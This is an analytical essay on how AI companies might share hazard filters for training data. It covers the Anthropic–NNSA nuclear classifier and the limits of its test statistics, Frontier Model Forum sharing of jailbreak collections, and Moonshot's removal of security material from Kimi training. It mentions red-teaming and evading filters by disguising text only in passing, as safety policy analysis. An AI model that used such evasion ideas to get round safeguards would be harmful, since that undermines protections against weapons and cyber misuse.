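For many purposes, nobody outside the custodian needs a copy of the documents, which could leak. A developer could send its classifier to the custodian, which would run it on the hidden documents and report the recall and false positive rate. Companies may accept this more readily than uploading their training data, since a classifier reveals much less about their business. The custodian could start with the 200 or so real documents needed for such a test.

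The way the custodian is funded would affect its independence. If AI companies paid annual fees, they could threaten to leave when it reported that their filters worked badly. A donor who gives a single endowment has less influence afterwards, but the custodian of a text corpus would have continuing costs that are hard to predict. Experts would have to add new documents as science and models advance.

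A custodian would also need to be able to move files to a stricter or looser tier as risks change. IBBIS plans for risks that subside, as they may when companies update their screening software, but a collection of papers may become more dangerous as AI models improve. Moving a file to a stricter tier doesn't restrict copies already shared, so a custodian should start with tight restrictions and relax them later.

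## The US nuclear classifier and the sharing of filters between AI companies

AI companies could share filters directly with one another without waiting for a custodian, and governments could contribute knowledge that no company has. One project attempts both for nuclear weapons, a subject whose most dangerous facts are classified. In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, announced a classifier they had developed together. It flags conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that seem to concern weapons development. It does not filter training data, but its makers still had to exchange knowledge about a dangerous subject without exchanging secrets. Anthropic promised to share the approach with its competitors.

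### Two organisations that couldn't show each other their data

NNSA could not give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic found this harder to deal with than the technical work. The two sides proceeded in stages:

1. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators, which separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
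3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
5. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

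The indicators served as labelling instructions with the classified parts left out. The experts who wrote them knew more than they could list, and the checks in the last stage let them use some of that extra knowledge, because they could tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without explaining why. Each correction reveals a little about where the experts draw the line, so an agency could not safely answer unlimited questions this way, but checking a few hundred synthetic prompts probably reveals little.

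Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported during the red-teaming that Anthropic had not disclosed the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories. The 2025 announcement doesn't include the findings, the indicators or the prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Claude knew about weapons, or whether an independent expert would find the indicators sensible.

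### What 300 prompts can establish

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. It did not state how many prompts were of each kind, but the figures imply the answer. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so if *s* is the share of prompts that were concerning:

*s* × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

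*s* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 73%

In a set of 300, that makes about 219 concerning prompts and 81 harmless ones. The classifier missed 11 of the concerning prompts. Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the true share of concerning prompts could be from 71 to 75 per cent.

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. It is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

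| Harmless items tested without a mistake | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 81 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The difference between false positive rates of 3.7 and 0.1 per cent matters a great deal for a chatbot, because few people who mention nuclear subjects want to build a bomb. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 such conversations are concerning. At 0.1 per cent, the classifier would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with 9 or 10 concerning ones, few enough for a small team to review. At 3.7 per cent, it would flag about 3,700 harmless ones. Anthropic can't distinguish between these two rates with its test, so it did not have enough evidence to say that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

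The detection rate is more reliable, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test, which Anthropic acknowledges were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Anthropic doesn't mention keeping a fresh set of prompts for the final measurement. If it adjusted the classifier on the same prompts it used for the published figures, those figures overstate the classifier's accuracy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Axios corrected the story, which had at first described the 5.2 per cent of missed prompts as false alarms.

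### False alarms and the charge of theatre

As an experiment, Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it soon raised false alarms, which it had not done in the test. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless.

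The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because their prompts were deliberately concerning. Anthropic has judged that the classifier performs well on real traffic, but it hasn't published a false positive rate for that traffic or the number of conversations flagged. The detection rate would be hard to measure in any case, since nobody knows how many concerning conversations the classifier missed.

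Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, summarises her view that Anthropic's promise is "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Her objection is strongest against any suggestion that the classifier stops Claude from leaking secrets, since Anthropic hasn't published evidence that Claude had any. But a model without secrets can still be dangerous if it helps someone to find, combine and check public facts, which is what Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the similar case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon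 on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. A classifier could also alert a company to someone's intentions even if Claude's answers were useless.

Such help might still matter less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. If so, nuclear classifiers and training filters address the smaller part of the problem. They would still have some value, particularly against a state that already has material, but a strong result on prompts would be a poor measure of how much safer they make people.

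### From conversations to training documents

Anthropic could not run the classifier on its pretraining data without changing it, because a document, unlike a conversation, does not show what somebody wants. An indicator based on a user's requests or persistence would have no equivalent in a web page. Some hazardous documents may also be tables that never mention weapons, and an alarming newspaper article may contain no useful detail. NNSA's experts would have to rewrite the indicators to describe content, and Anthropic would have to retrain the classifier on documents, probably split into chunks.

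False alarms would be less of a problem than they are for a chatbot. Suppose a web collection includes 400,000 harmless documents on nuclear subjects. At a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent, the filter would remove about 14,800 of them, which would hardly affect a large model unless they were concentrated in one field, such as reactor safety. The developer could therefore lower the threshold to catch more of the dangerous documents. Unlike the second system, the developer could not look at several conversations together, but it could review all the flagged pages from one website as a group.

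Testing a nuclear filter would be much harder. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that a classifier that did well on synthetic documents could fail on real ones, so the test would need real web pages. Only people with access to classified information can reliably judge some of those pages. But if an official marks a public page as dangerous because it is correct, the mark itself may reveal a secret. The Department of Energy faced this problem in 1979, when it classified a letter from physicists who had only pointed to published sources.

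NNSA could itself test the company's classifier, as a custodian would, to avoid handing over labelled pages. Using the finished filter would still create a hazard, because anyone who obtained the list of removed pages would have a collection chosen with the help of government weapons experts. An attacker would trust that list more than one made by a language model. Broader indicators would reduce this hazard. If the filter removed everything on a topic, a page's removal would show only that it was about that topic, not that it was correct. But the model would then be trained on less ordinary physics.

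The security of nuclear sites raises a similar difficulty. The Forum's paper focuses on theft and sabotage, including the concern that AI could combine scattered public information about a site into a plan of attack. It mentions removing certain information from models as a possible safeguard, but describes the effectiveness of data filtering as an open question. A filter would need to recognise sensitive facts about particular sites. A blocklist of those facts would be close to a list of the sites' weak points, so leaking it would be worse than leaking a list of scientific terms.

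### What reached the other companies

Anthropic wrote that it would share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, hoping that other developers could build similar safeguards in partnership with NNSA. It also wrote that it was "making these resources available" to other leading companies. It did not say whether the resources were a description of the method, the indicators or the classifier's weights.

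A competitor with only the method would need its own agreement with NNSA and perhaps its own year of red-teaming. With the indicators, it could start building a classifier immediately, and with the weights, it could start monitoring conversations the same week. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That claim makes most sense if those companies would receive more than the method. But NNSA wrote the indicators for Anthropic's staff and would presumably have to agree before anyone else saw them.

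The Frontier Model Forum has published little that would settle the matter. Its January 2026 paper on nuclear security links to Anthropic's classifier as an example of a safeguard but adds no detail. The paper leaves out weapons design because experts advised that progress on it would require highly classified information. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, publications on creating nuclear threats may introduce "significant information and attention hazards", so the Forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it. None of the titles listed in the Forum's *Publications* up to July 2026 is about the classifier or filters for training data.

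Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information privately under an agreement signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in AI models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had exchanged details of security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on risky biology and cybersecurity prompts. The update doesn't mention the nuclear classifier or any pretraining filter, though members may have shared either one confidentially. It remains unclear whether another company has adopted the classifier.

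The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could probably cover a hazard filter. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, all related to safety or security. One is safe model development, and the example given is synthetic data for fine-tuning. Members that received a labelled corpus would at least have promised to use it only for these purposes, which is more than the WMDP form required. But the promise doesn't protect the corpus from theft, and if all six members held a copy, it could be stolen from any of them.

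Sharing a filter is fairly easy technically. OpenAI reused an existing CBRN filter when it prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). A filter made for one model can serve another, at least within a company. The obstacles to sharing between companies are mostly commercial and legal.

### Why companies hold back

O'Brien and colleagues put companies' silence about pretraining down to competition and copyright, and Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune the same. But the parts of a filter differ greatly in how much they reveal about the training data:

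| Part | What the recipient saves | What it reveals about the sender's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Experts' time spent setting boundaries | Almost nothing |
| Classifier trained on public or synthetic text | Labelling and training | Little |
| Classifier trained on the sender's own documents | Labelling and training | Possibly which documents the sender had |
| Record of removed documents | Much of the work of searching | Websites and publications the sender had copied |

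Fear of copyright suits is a good reason for a company to withhold its record of removed documents, but a weak reason to withhold the whole filter. A publisher suing for infringement could use the record to show that the company had copied the publisher's journals. The company could still share a definition, or a classifier that had never been trained on its private data.

A company that receives a filter doesn't have to reveal anything about its own data, whereas the sender takes some risk and has already paid for the work. This encourages companies to wait for someone else to build one. Suppose a good labelled corpus would cost $2 million and be worth $500,000 to each of six companies. It would be worth $3 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. The companies could split the cost, or a government could pay. The incentive to wait is weaker once a company has built a filter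 for its own models, since sharing a copy adds little expense. The owner may even benefit from sharing, because a disaster caused by a competitor's model could bring strict regulation for everyone.

Sharing filters also raises legal concerns, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. If companies jointly decided which subjects to keep out of all their models, that could look like an agreement to limit their products. Sharing a filter that a competitor is free to change or ignore would be easier to defend. The Forum reports that its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance and protect intellectual property, so members have at least a starting point for such exchanges.

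Liability can discourage companies from sharing filters and from using shared ones. If a shared filter misses a dangerous paper, the recipient may blame the sender. A recipient that raises the filter's threshold to keep more biology text may later have to explain in court why it weakened a safeguard that its competitors used. The Forum warns more generally that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, legal liability or loss of a competitive advantage, or if the law is unclear. It also advises governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report an incident, because a developer that told others its filter had failed might then cause an official investigation of itself.

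These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum represents the companies that have them, and its advice would keep a good deal of information from regulators. A government could compromise by protecting what companies share about a filter's mistakes while requiring them to publish basic figures on how well it works.

### One shared filter or several separate ones

A common filter could give every model the same blind spot. That sounds clearly worse than having six companies build their own, but it depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose each filter has 90 per cent recall, and a particular dangerous document is in everyone's data. If the six filters make independent mistakes, the chance that the document gets past at least one of them is:

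1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 47%

With one shared filter, the chance that the document gets through is only 10 per cent, but if it does, it reaches all six models. An attacker who can try every model needs only one that has learned the material, so the attacker would do better against six separate filters than against one shared filter of the same quality.

The shared filter has other weaknesses that the calculation leaves out. If someone finds a way to disguise text so the filter misses it, the same method works against every company that uses the filter. Users also can't turn to a competitor for a better answer when a mistaken entry has removed useful research. Mistakes may last longer too, since nobody has a different filter to compare it with.

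Separate filters make it possible to estimate how much all of them have missed. Suppose companies A and B run their filters on the same public collection, and experts confirm that each found 900 dangerous documents, 810 of which were the same. B found 810 of A's 900, or 90 per cent. If B's filter is equally good at finding documents that A missed, its 900 are about 90 per cent of the total:

total ≈ (900 × 900) / 810 = 1,000

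The two filters found 990 different documents between them, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method gives too low a total if the filters tend to miss the same documents, as they probably would if both companies had trained them on the WMDP papers. A neutral organisation could compare the results and return only the estimates, because giving each company the documents the other found would create a larger and more dangerous list.

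The most useful kind of sharing would therefore add to a company's own filter instead of replacing it. If two filters with 90 per cent recall made independent mistakes, a company that ran both would miss 1 per cent of the dangerous documents. The two would also remove almost 2 per cent of the harmless text if each had a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Large developers can tolerate that loss and have the staff to run several filters. A small developer with no filter gains far more from its first one, even if that filter has the same blind spots as everybody else's.

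### Governments as intermediaries

Under Anthropic's plan for other companies to work with NNSA, the agency could decide who saw the indicators, update them for everyone and notice if two companies drew the boundary differently, without letting companies see one another's data. This arrangement suits nuclear weapons because the government has knowledge that companies lack and that the law already restricts. It would suit biology less well, since most of the relevant experts and papers are outside government.

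The arrangement also depends on the agency's time and goodwill. If every developer needed a year of red-teaming by cleared staff, NNSA could probably serve only a few, most likely large American companies. A government that supplied indicators for every subject would gain considerable influence over what models may learn. The nuclear indicators affect only which conversations Anthropic reviews, but if a developer used the same list to filter pretraining data, the model would never learn the facts that were filtered out, and the public could not read the list.

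Some proposals would create a more permanent meeting place. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre. In other areas of security, fusion centres combine information from several agencies. One for AI could tell developers about a dangerous subject that their filters had missed, but it would then hold a sensitive list of such subjects.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards organisation without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight and are now modelling the organisation on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Such an organisation could set a minimum recall for members'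 filters and test the filters on hidden documents without requiring anyone to use a common filter. But its founders would write the standard they had to meet, and companies outside the group might not accept it.

Export rules could restrict sharing across borders. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malicious software, and restricting exports of tools that help find software flaws. The draft covers tools rather than filters, but a Chinese developer might still hesitate to send a foreign company the attack material it had removed from its training data, because that material could help build those tools. American companies would face similar questions about sending NNSA's indicators abroad, since a classification level that lets Anthropic's staff read a list of indicators does not make the list legal to export.

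### Moonshot, outside the Forum

These arrangements leave out some of the developers that most need a filter. The Forum's sharing agreement covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Moonshot AI is not a member, and anyone can download its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Monitoring conversations can't prevent misuse of a downloaded model, so Moonshot tried to weaken the model's hacking ability before releasing it.

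Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot did not filter the pretraining data from the start. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's explanation that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the extra training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training. One was mid-training, which comes between pretraining and the final polishing, and the other was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept general programming.

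The model still improved greatly. On Moonshot's test, it had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
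| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Without the removals, the additional training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The removals prevented 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker can choose among targets and doesn't need to succeed every time. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining gain. If so, better filtering of security material would not help much unless it also made the model a worse programmer.

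The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model after its release and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, four months before Moonshot announced its model, and no earlier open-weight model had reached this level. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive cyber skills, and it now thinks that gap has broadly held. The removals evidently did not set Moonshot's model back by much.

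Moonshot did not aim to remove the skill entirely. AsiaOne reports that when the company announced the model, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The rule is clear, and AISI's results are roughly consistent with it. But under it, the permitted level can rise with every closed release, even though closed models keep safeguards that downloaded models lose. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

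Moonshot published enough for other developers to learn from its result but not to repeat the work. Maier describes the announcement as a launch post, not a technical report, and found no information in it about the training data. In the post, Moonshot explains where it removed material and how the test score changed. A developer would also need to know how the company recognised security material, how much it removed and how it separated attacks from ordinary defensive programming. Moonshot has been more open about other engineering work. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, it had already released a technical report and parts of its own infrastructure with Kimi K3.

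The Forum hopes to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. Moonshot would be a useful partner because so many people can download its models, but American companies would find it difficult to work with. Constantin notes that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. American developers are unlikely to send it a confidential blocklist, and NNSA is even less likely to. For now, Moonshot and its American competitors can learn about one another's filters mainly from what they publish.

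Moonshot could publish much more at little risk. A written rule for telling attack material from ordinary security advice would help other open-weight developers, and so would the share of data it removed at each stage. It should be more careful with the reinforcement-learning tasks, because anyone who wants to restore a model's hacking skill could train it directly on a set of automatically scored hacking exercises. Moonshot could still report how much of the 9.5-point difference came from each stage, which other developers would like to know, without releasing the exercises.
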